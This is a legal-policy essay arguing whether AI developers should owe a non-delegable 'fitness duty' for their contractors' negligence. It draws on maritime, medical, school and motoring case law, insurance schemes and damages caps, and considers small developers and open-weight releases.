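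Other research suggests that liability also causes waste. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue over negligent treatment but their family members could. It found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital treatment by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that certain limits on liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

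Studies of medical liability differ on how much it improves safety. They cover different reforms, patients and measures of harm, so their differing results could all be correct. Liability probably prevents some mistakes and also leads doctors to give some treatment that does no good. A fitness duty could similarly lead AI developers to run some tests that prevent failures and others that do no good.

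Medical implants show how liability can affect a supply chain. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants containing Teflon that it had bought from DuPont. When many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt and patients sued DuPont. DuPont's defense largely succeeded, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that patents for implants fell by roughly a third after this change, relative to patents for other medical devices.

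Suppliers became frightened partly because Vitek, which made the finished product, could not pay. A fitness duty on a solvent developer would give victims less reason to sue its suppliers. But if the developer could not pay either, victims might still sue data firms or cloud companies, and those suppliers might withdraw.

These studies show that liability changes behaviour. None of them compared companies that were liable for their contractors with companies that were not, so they don't show how large the fitness duty's effect would be.

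### Who would insure the duty?

Most shipowners insure their liabilities through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are mutual insurers such as Gard, Steamship Mutual and the UK P&I Club. Members own the club, pay contributions in advance and may have to pay more if claims are unexpectedly high. The largest clubs share big claims with one another and buy reinsurance for still larger ones. A club can inspect a member's ship and restrict its cover until the owner makes repairs, which gives the other members some protection against a careless owner.

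AI developers could form a club, but there are few frontier developers to share its losses. Those losses might also occur at the same time. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, point out that many products may depend on the same model, so one fault could cause failures in all of them. A shipowners' club rarely faces the risk that one defect will sink many ships at once.

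Commercial insurers have been cautious about covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. Munich Re, however, has sold specialist cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from faulty AI tools in 2025.

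The largest developers may not be able to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would not cover the $500 million loss in the example.

A legislature could require developers or their contractors to buy insurance. Companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses that they would otherwise leave to victims. If the testing firm with $10 million had to insure against the whole $500 million loss, a fair premium would be $10 million without the check and $2.5 million with it. The check would cost $3 million and save the firm $7.5 million in premiums, so the firm would run it.

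Compulsory insurance gives the firm a reason to run the check properly only if the insurer knows whether it has done so. Otherwise the firm pays the same premium whether or not it runs the check properly, and it no longer has even its own $10 million at risk. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. When insurers cannot observe care, it may be better to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, although this could exclude small firms that would have worked safely.

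Insurers of AI could fairly easily confirm that a test took place. Judging its quality would be harder, and they have few past claims to help them estimate the cost of a new kind of failure. Compulsory insurance would therefore be safer if it started with specific precautions, such as approval before large payments, and expanded as insurers learned more.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil and colleagues propose strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that no insurer could cover. A developer would pay these larger damages when a smaller accident reveals that it created such a risk, because after a catastrophe there may be no company left to sue, or no working court.

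For example, suppose a fault has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. If a court added $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would expect to pay 1% of that, which is also $100 million, and would have a reason to fix the fault before either event.

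One difficulty is that the court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened. Another is that a developer with less than $10 billion could not pay the award, so its incentive would again be too weak. The award would also be 1,000 times the compensation for the accident, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct or conscious disregard of a danger, and they would rarely find either in a developer whose contractor alone was careless.

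Hyperdimensional suggests another model, taken from nuclear power, for catastrophic AI risks once people understand them better. American reactor operators buy commercial insurance, and all of them must contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its policy covers. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' reactors. A similar arrangement among AI developers would raise more money for victims than one developer could, but still not enough for the largest disasters.

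### Would it slow innovation?

Hyperdimensional argues that American innovation has done best where liability is limited, as with COVID vaccines, rocket launches and online communication. It credits much of the country's recent growth to software companies that customers find hard to sue, and warns that liability could halt that growth.

The examples show that limited liability can encourage a new industry, but they leave out industries such as cars and aircraft, which grew despite heavy litigation. In some cases the government also replaced lawsuits with another way to pay victims. For example, the United States protects makers of routine childhood vaccines from most claims, but runs a fund that compensates people injured by the vaccines.

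Weil answers that governments should subsidise AI research that benefits the public and still make developers pay for harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would work. Strict liability gives a developer a strong reason to make its model refuse requests for code that is probably for a harmless purpose but that a criminal could misuse. A large grant would not change that, because the developer could keep the money and still have the model refuse. The government would have to subsidise particular useful capabilities, which would require considerable expertise.

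A fitness duty would interfere less with such decisions, because an agent would not be unfit merely for providing code that a prudent developer would allow. Careful developers would still have to pay for lawyers, records and mistaken judgments. Haykel describes an alternative that gives developers immunity in return for independent audits and public disclosures. That would give them more certainty, but the auditors would have to set high enough standards, since victims could no longer sue over a danger the audits missed.

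Courts can reduce the cost of ordinary negligence cases by dismissing weak ones early. Under a fitness duty, early dismissal would be harder once a claimant had shown that an agent was unfit, because the developer would then have to prove its diligence. To keep weak claims from becoming expensive, judges would have to examine the evidence of unfitness carefully before ordering a developer to explain years of its contractors' work.

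## Is it fair to make a careful developer pay for a contractor's negligence?

Even if a fitness duty made agents safer, it would sometimes make developers pay when they had done nothing wrong. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that controls warehouse machines. The developer hires the most respected testing firm it can find, gives the testers all the time they ask for, and has its own engineers review the testing plan. One tester skips the emergency-stop tests and records them as passed, which no reasonable check by the developer would have revealed. Six months later, a machine the agent controls crushes a visitor's hand.

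The developer can say it did everything anyone could ask. Another developer might act the same way, happen to hire a careful tester, and pay nothing. The testing firm was paid for the work and was in the best position to prevent the mistake. The shipping insurer Gard thought many people would see the carrier's rule as "an unfairly heavy responsibility" for the same reason.

The legal scholar Glanville Williams made a general case against non-delegable duties in *Liability for Independent Contractors* (1956). Lady Hale summarised his argument in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). Williams thought only the person at fault should be liable. He argued that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them, and that the occasional contractor who could not pay did not justify complicated rules.

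The careful developer did nothing wrong, but neither did the visitor. If the testing firm ends up paying, the developer has little to complain about. The case is hard when the firm cannot pay, or when the visitor cannot find out which firm was careless, because the loss must then fall on either the visitor or the developer.

Control over the work is a weaker reason to make the developer pay than it seems, because the developer could not control what the tester did that day. It did control whether to release the agent, which safeguards to include, and whether to rely on one set of tests. Profit is a better reason, since the developer released the agent to make money and the visitor gained nothing from it. But a developer also profits from releases that go wrong when nobody is at fault, so this argument supports strict liability at least as well as a fitness duty.

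The developer also chose the testing firm, and could have asked for proof of insurance or hired another firm. The visitor probably didn't know the testing firm existed.

### A driver and her mechanic

The California Supreme Court relied on similar reasons in *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), in which the careful defendant was an ordinary motorist. Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she drove up behind Kathleen Maloney, who had stopped at a traffic light, and the cars collided. About three months earlier, a mechanic at a petrol station had overhauled Rath's brakes and fitted a hydraulic hose badly, so that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. The same mechanic had inspected the car after another collision two weeks before the accident.

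The court accepted that Rath had been careful, because only a mechanic would have noticed the problem. It refused to make motorists strictly liable for brake failures. Chief Justice Traynor explained that strict liability would need new rules to decide who owed what to whom, for example when a pedestrian stumbles on broken pavement and makes one driver swerve into another who is speeding. He thought the legislature should write those rules. A non-delegable duty left the ordinary rules of negligence in place and only made the mechanic's negligence count against Rath.

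Traynor thought this was fair because Rath benefited most from the car's use and had chosen the mechanic. She could insist on a mechanic who was able to pay damages and demand an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse her. He also considered liability insurance a proper cost of driving. In a companion case, *Clark v. Dziabas*, there was no evidence of who had soldered a brake line or when. The California Supreme Court said the car's owner had to show that the failure was not due to any agent's negligence.

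Few motorists could get an indemnity from a garage. A large AI developer negotiating a testing contract has a much better chance of getting one, so Traynor's reasons apply more strongly to the developer than they did to Rath.

The legal basis is harder to transfer to AI agents. California had a statute requiring working brakes, and the court relied on rules about equipment that threatens death or serious injury unless it is carefully maintained. Those rules might cover an agent that controls heavy machines, but probably not one that deletes a wholesaler's customer database.

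### A school and its swimming teacher

English courts allow fewer non-delegable duties. In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex. She sued the council responsible for the school, alleging among other things that the swimming teacher and lifeguard had been negligent. Neither worked for the council, which had hired an independent business to provide the lessons. In *Woodland*, the UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the teacher and lifeguard had been negligent, but left the facts for a trial.

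Lord Sumption identified five features of cases like this one:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or depends on the defendant for protection, as a child, patient or prisoner does.
2. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's care, and gives the defendant a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
4. The defendant has handed part of the duty to someone else, along with the care of the claimant that goes with it.
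5. That person was careless in the very task the defendant handed over.

The warehouse visitor had no say in the testing, and the testing firm was careless in the task the developer gave it. But the developer never had the visitor in its care, so it could not have passed that care to the firm. A hospital that uses an agent to treat its patients fits the list much better than the company that made the agent. An English court would have to go well beyond *Woodland* to impose a fitness duty owed to strangers.

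Showing that AI agents are dangerous would also not be enough to justify a non-delegable duty. Lord Sumption said that such a duty cannot depend simply on how risky an activity is, since ordinary negligence law can already require more care when the risk is greater. He wanted to prevent the exception from "eating up the rule".

He put aside an older group of cases about hazardous work, many of which he thought rested on arbitrary distinctions. In one of them, *The Pass of Ballater* (1942), somebody had failed to test a ship's cofferdam for gas, an omission similar to a missed AI safety test. The judge held the defendants liable even if the failure was their consulting engineer's, because the work involved dangerous materials. A court might treat the warehouse agent in the same way, but it would be unlikely to do so for an agent that books meetings.

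Lord Sumption's reasons for thinking the rule fair to schools are more useful. Parents usually know nothing about a school's contractors, and only the school can check the contractors' competence. Schools once used their own staff for most of this work and were liable when those staff were negligent, so the new duty mainly preserved a liability that outsourcing would have removed. The duty also had limits. A school would not normally be liable for a zookeeper's carelessness during a school trip, because it had never undertaken to do the zookeeper's job.

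Lady Hale imagined three girls injured in swimming lessons by equally careless teachers. Amelia attends an expensive private school, which is liable under its contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is liable as their employer. Clara's small state-funded school hires a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she alone would have no claim against her school. Lady Hale thought ordinary people would find this perplexing. Someone injured by an AI agent might find it equally odd if their claim against the developer depended on whether it employed the careless tester or hired a contractor.

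She also thought Williams's argument about rich contractors was out of date, because large organisations may now outsource their responsibilities to much poorer firms with little or no insurance. That could well be true of a frontier developer that hires a small data-labelling firm, though some cloud companies are richer than the developers they serve.

### A bargain that strangers never made

The main weakness of the shipping comparison is that cargo owners are commercial parties with a contract. They can insure their goods for the voyage and agree on a price for carriage that reflects the risks they accept, but the warehouse visitor could do neither.

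This gives the visitor a stronger moral claim to compensation than a cargo owner has, but it weakens the argument that the duty is fair to the developer. The carrier's duty came with defences and a cap on claims for each package. A further cap, based on a ship's tonnage, limits the total that its owner must pay after an accident. When the *Nicholas H* sank in 1986 with more than $6 million of cargo, the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner because of the tonnage cap. A developer that owed strangers an unlimited duty would be in a worse position than a shipowner.

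But if the developer's liability were similarly capped, people who had received nothing in return would bear the rest of the loss. Shipping law already allows this, because the tonnage limit also applies when a ship injures outsiders or damages their property. American law likewise capped what the *Colima*'s owner had to pay for a sinking that killed most of the people aboard. These limits show that lawmakers have been willing to protect shipowners at the expense of victims, but not that they were right to do so.

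A cap on the developer's liability is easier to justify against a business customer, which may pay less for the agent because of the cap. To apply the cap to strangers with serious injuries, a legislature would need a better reason or a public fund to pay the rest of their damages.

### Getting the money back

The developer may be able to recover the cost from the contractor. In 1881 Lord Blackburn said that a person with a non-delegable duty may bargain for an indemnity from the contractor, but remains liable to anyone injured. In *Honeywill and Stein v Larkin Brothers* (1934), a company hired photographers to take pictures in a theatre, and their flash started a fire. The company compensated the theatre's owner, then recovered the money from the photographers. Williams pointed out in a footnote to *Liability for Independent Contractors* that the rule caused no hardship in that case, but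 would also apply if the contractor were insolvent and the indemnity worthless.

A contract can limit the developer's recourse even when the contractor could pay in full. Suppose the warehouse visitor's damages are $2 million. The testing firm charged $300,000, and its contract caps its liability to the developer at twice that fee. The developer recovers $600,000 and bears the other $1.4 million.

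Holding the developer to the cap is not obviously unfair, because the developer agreed to it and may have paid less for the tests as a result. But if every competent tester insisted on a similar cap, the developer would have had little choice. A legislature could forbid such caps, but small testing firms might then be unable to take the work. It could also let the parties divide the risk themselves, as long as their contract did not reduce what the visitor received.

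The cap does not bind the visitor, who never agreed to it. In principle the visitor could sue the testing firm for the full $2 million, but only if the firm owed the visitor a duty of care.

### The surveyor who changed his mind

The House of Lords considered a similar question about ship inspectors in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), usually called *The Nicholas H*. The ship was carrying lead and zinc from South America when its hull cracked, and it anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for the Japanese classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. The owners objected, and the surveyor approved temporary repairs instead. The ship sailed on 2 March 1986, the new welding cracked the next day, and the ship sank on 9 March without loss of life.

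The cargo owners sued NKK for the roughly $5.7 million they had not recovered from the shipowner. The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and that his carelessness had caused the loss. They still held, by four to one, that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

Lord Steyn gave the main judgment. Shipowners and cargo owners had arranged their insurance around the Hague Rules and the tonnage limit, and a claim against NKK would let cargo owners avoid both. He expected classification societies to pass the cost on to shipowners. NKK was also a non-profit body that worked for safety at sea and carried out about 14,500 surveys a year. He feared that liability would make such societies defensive, and that they might refuse to inspect the ships that most needed inspection.

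NKK's lawyer had also relied on *The Muncaster Castle*. He argued that because the shipowner already had a non-delegable duty to look after the cargo, there was no need to impose another on the society.

Lord Lloyd disagreed with the majority. He thought a repairer who negligently failed to secure an inspection cover would be liable to the cargo owners, and he saw no reason to excuse a surveyor who negligently told the repairer to use four bolts instead of six. He also pointed out that the court had no evidence about what insurance for classification societies would cost. He thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives depended on his decision.

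An AI evaluator could use the majority's reasoning against a business customer that had agreed to cap its claims against the developer. The evaluator's best argument would fail against the warehouse visitor, who never agreed to a cap and so could not be suing the evaluator to avoid one. The evaluator could still raise the concern about defensive testing and argue that it serves the public, though the public-service argument fits a nonprofit such as METR better than a firm that sells tests for profit.

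In one respect, an AI evaluator has a better defence than NKK had, because few evaluators can stop a release. NKK's surveyor could in practice keep the ship in port, since nobody would insure or charter it at a reasonable price if it lost its classification.

An English court could therefore well find that the testing firm owed the visitor nothing. If the developer was not liable either, because it had chosen the firm carefully, the visitor would have no claim against anyone, even though everyone agreed that the firm had been negligent. This is one of the strongest arguments for the fitness duty.

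A statute could go further and protect evaluators from victims' claims when the developer is liable for their work. Evaluators would then have less reason to avoid the riskiest agents, and the developer could still recover from the evaluator under their contract. But victims would depend entirely on the developer's ability to pay, and if its liability were capped at a low amount, they might recover as small a share of their losses as the *Nicholas H*'s cargo owners did.

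### What went wrong on the American docks

American shipping law shows how combining a non-delegable duty with recourse can make the duty unworkable. Shipowners owed their crews a strict duty to provide a seaworthy ship, separate from their duty to cargo owners. In *Seas Shipping Co. v. Sieracki* (1946), the US Supreme Court considered whether they owed the same duty to dockworkers employed by someone else.

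Sieracki worked for a stevedoring company, which loads and unloads ships. In December 1942 he was lowering part of a railway car, weighing about eight tons, into a ship when a metal shackle broke. The equipment it supported fell and injured him. The shackle had been defective since it was forged, and the trial court found the ship's builders negligent for not testing it properly. The court did not think the shipowner had been negligent.

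The Supreme Court nevertheless held the shipowner liable, by five votes to three. Loading had traditionally been the crew's work. Dockworkers faced the same dangers as seamen and were equally unable to prevent them. The shipowner could spread the cost across the industry. The court thought an owner should not escape the duty by "parcelling out his operations" to other employers.

Under a 1927 federal law, dockworkers' employers paid injured workers a fixed compensation whether or not anyone had been careless, and in return the workers could not sue them. *Ryan Stevedoring Co. v. Pan-Atlantic Steamship Corp.* (1956) largely removed the protection this gave employers. A roll of pulpboard of about 3,200 pounds had broken loose and injured Frank Palazzolo because his employer's workers had not secured it properly. The employer's insurer had already paid $12,797.36 in compensation and medical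 costs. Palazzolo sued the shipowner, and a jury awarded him $75,000.

The US Supreme Court ordered the employer to reimburse the shipowner. It reasoned that the employer had implicitly promised the shipowner that it would load safely, and that the 1927 law did not bar a claim for breaking that promise. The employer could not complain that the shipowner should have noticed the bad loading. Justice Black, writing for four dissenting judges, said the decision "breaks promises the Act made both to employers and employees".

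In 1964 the US Supreme Court held that a stevedoring company that supplied defective equipment could be liable to reimburse the shipowner even if it had not been negligent. An injured worker could now sue the shipowner, who could in turn sue the worker's employer, even though neither company had been careless. *Longshoremen and Harbor Workers*, a note in the *Tulane Law Review*, describes "a legion of cases" among the three parties.

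Congress ended both kinds of claim in 1972. Dockworkers covered by the law could no longer sue for unseaworthiness, only for the shipowner's negligence. As *Addison v. Bulk Food Carriers Inc* explains, they received higher compensation from their employers instead. Shipowners lost their right to reimbursement, and Congress voided any contract that would restore it. A few workers outside the law kept the old claims, according to *Status of the Sieracki Seaman After the 1972 Amendments*.

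In a 1981 case about a faulty winch, the US Supreme Court read the reform as also rejecting non-delegable duties to protect dockworkers. A shipowner must hand over a reasonably safe ship and warn of hidden dangers, but can generally rely on the stevedoring company to do its own work safely. The shipowner may have to step in if it knows the company is using ship's equipment that is obviously dangerous.

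Opponents of a fitness duty could fairly cite this history. Congress tried to stop companies from being liable for each other's mistakes, and the courts avoided reviving that liability under another name. But the duty in *Sieracki* was strict, whereas a developer could escape a fitness duty by proving that everyone had been careful. Dockworkers also had a compensation scheme, which Congress made more generous when it removed their claim. People injured by AI agents generally have no such scheme unless they are hurt at work.

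The same circle could easily arise with an AI agent. Suppose the machine had crushed the hand of one of the warehouse's own employees, who receives workers' compensation and then sues the developer. If the developer's terms of service require customers to reimburse it for such claims, the warehouse owner would pay the full damages that compensation law was meant to spare it, even if only the testing firm had been careless. A statute could prevent this by allowing the developer to recover only from those whose negligence contributed to the harm, and never from an employer that compensation law protects.

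### Small developers and open weights

The visitor's injury is just as serious if the agent came from a company with five employees. *Maloney* and *Woodland* give little support for exempting small developers, since Rath was a private motorist and Lady Hale's example included a small school. Still, two of the reasons for the duty are weaker for a small developer. It may have to accept whatever terms a large cloud company or testing firm offers, and one claim could put it out of business even if it had been careful.

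Exempting small developers would leave their victims to bear the loss and encourage larger companies to release risky agents through small ones. A legislature could instead make it easier for small developers to prove they were careful, for example by approving a standard set of tests and records. The developer would still be liable if a contractor carried out those tests negligently.

A legislature could also cap a developer's liability, much as maritime law sets a shipowner's limit by the ship's tonnage. A cap based on the payments an agent can make, or the equipment it can operate, would reflect the harm it could do better than one based on the developer's revenue, because a small company's free agent might control thousands of machines. For the reasons already given, the cap should probably not apply to serious injuries unless a fund covers the losses above it.

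The companies involved could also share liability. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) proposes that courts treat doctors, hospitals and the makers of medical AI as one enterprise and hold them strictly liable. An injured patient would then have an easier claim, because the court would not need to sort out each participant's fault to establish liability.

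Sharing liability works less well between a developer and its contractors. If each paid only in proportion to its own fault, the careful developer in the warehouse example would pay nothing, and the visitor would be no better off than under ordinary negligence law. If each were liable for the whole loss, a small data firm might have to pay for a mistake by a developer thousands of times its size. That seems less fair than making the developer pay for the data firm's mistakes, since the firm has no say in whether to release the agent.

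Developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download have a different objection. They may earn nothing from a particular user and may not have offered the model for the use that caused the harm. A warehouse company that builds its own agent on a research model, for example, should owe the duty itself.

The objection is weaker when the publisher offers a complete agent for a particular use and one of its contractors was careless before publication. The publisher controlled that work as much as any other developer would have. The agent's being free should not matter much either, because a company may give away an agent to attract customers for its other services.

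Lord Sumption reasoned in *Woodland* that a parent who leaves a child with a swimming teacher would not normally be liable for the teacher's negligence. He thought it reasonable to expect more of a state school, which also charges no fees but provides a service through paid professionals. By analogy, a hobbyist who shares a model should not owe a fitness duty, but a company that pays staff and contractors to prepare an agent should, even if it gives the agent away. The EU's exemption for non-commercial free software makes a similar distinction. If a fitness duty exempted every open-weight release, a company could avoid it by publishing its agent's weights on the day it began selling the agent.
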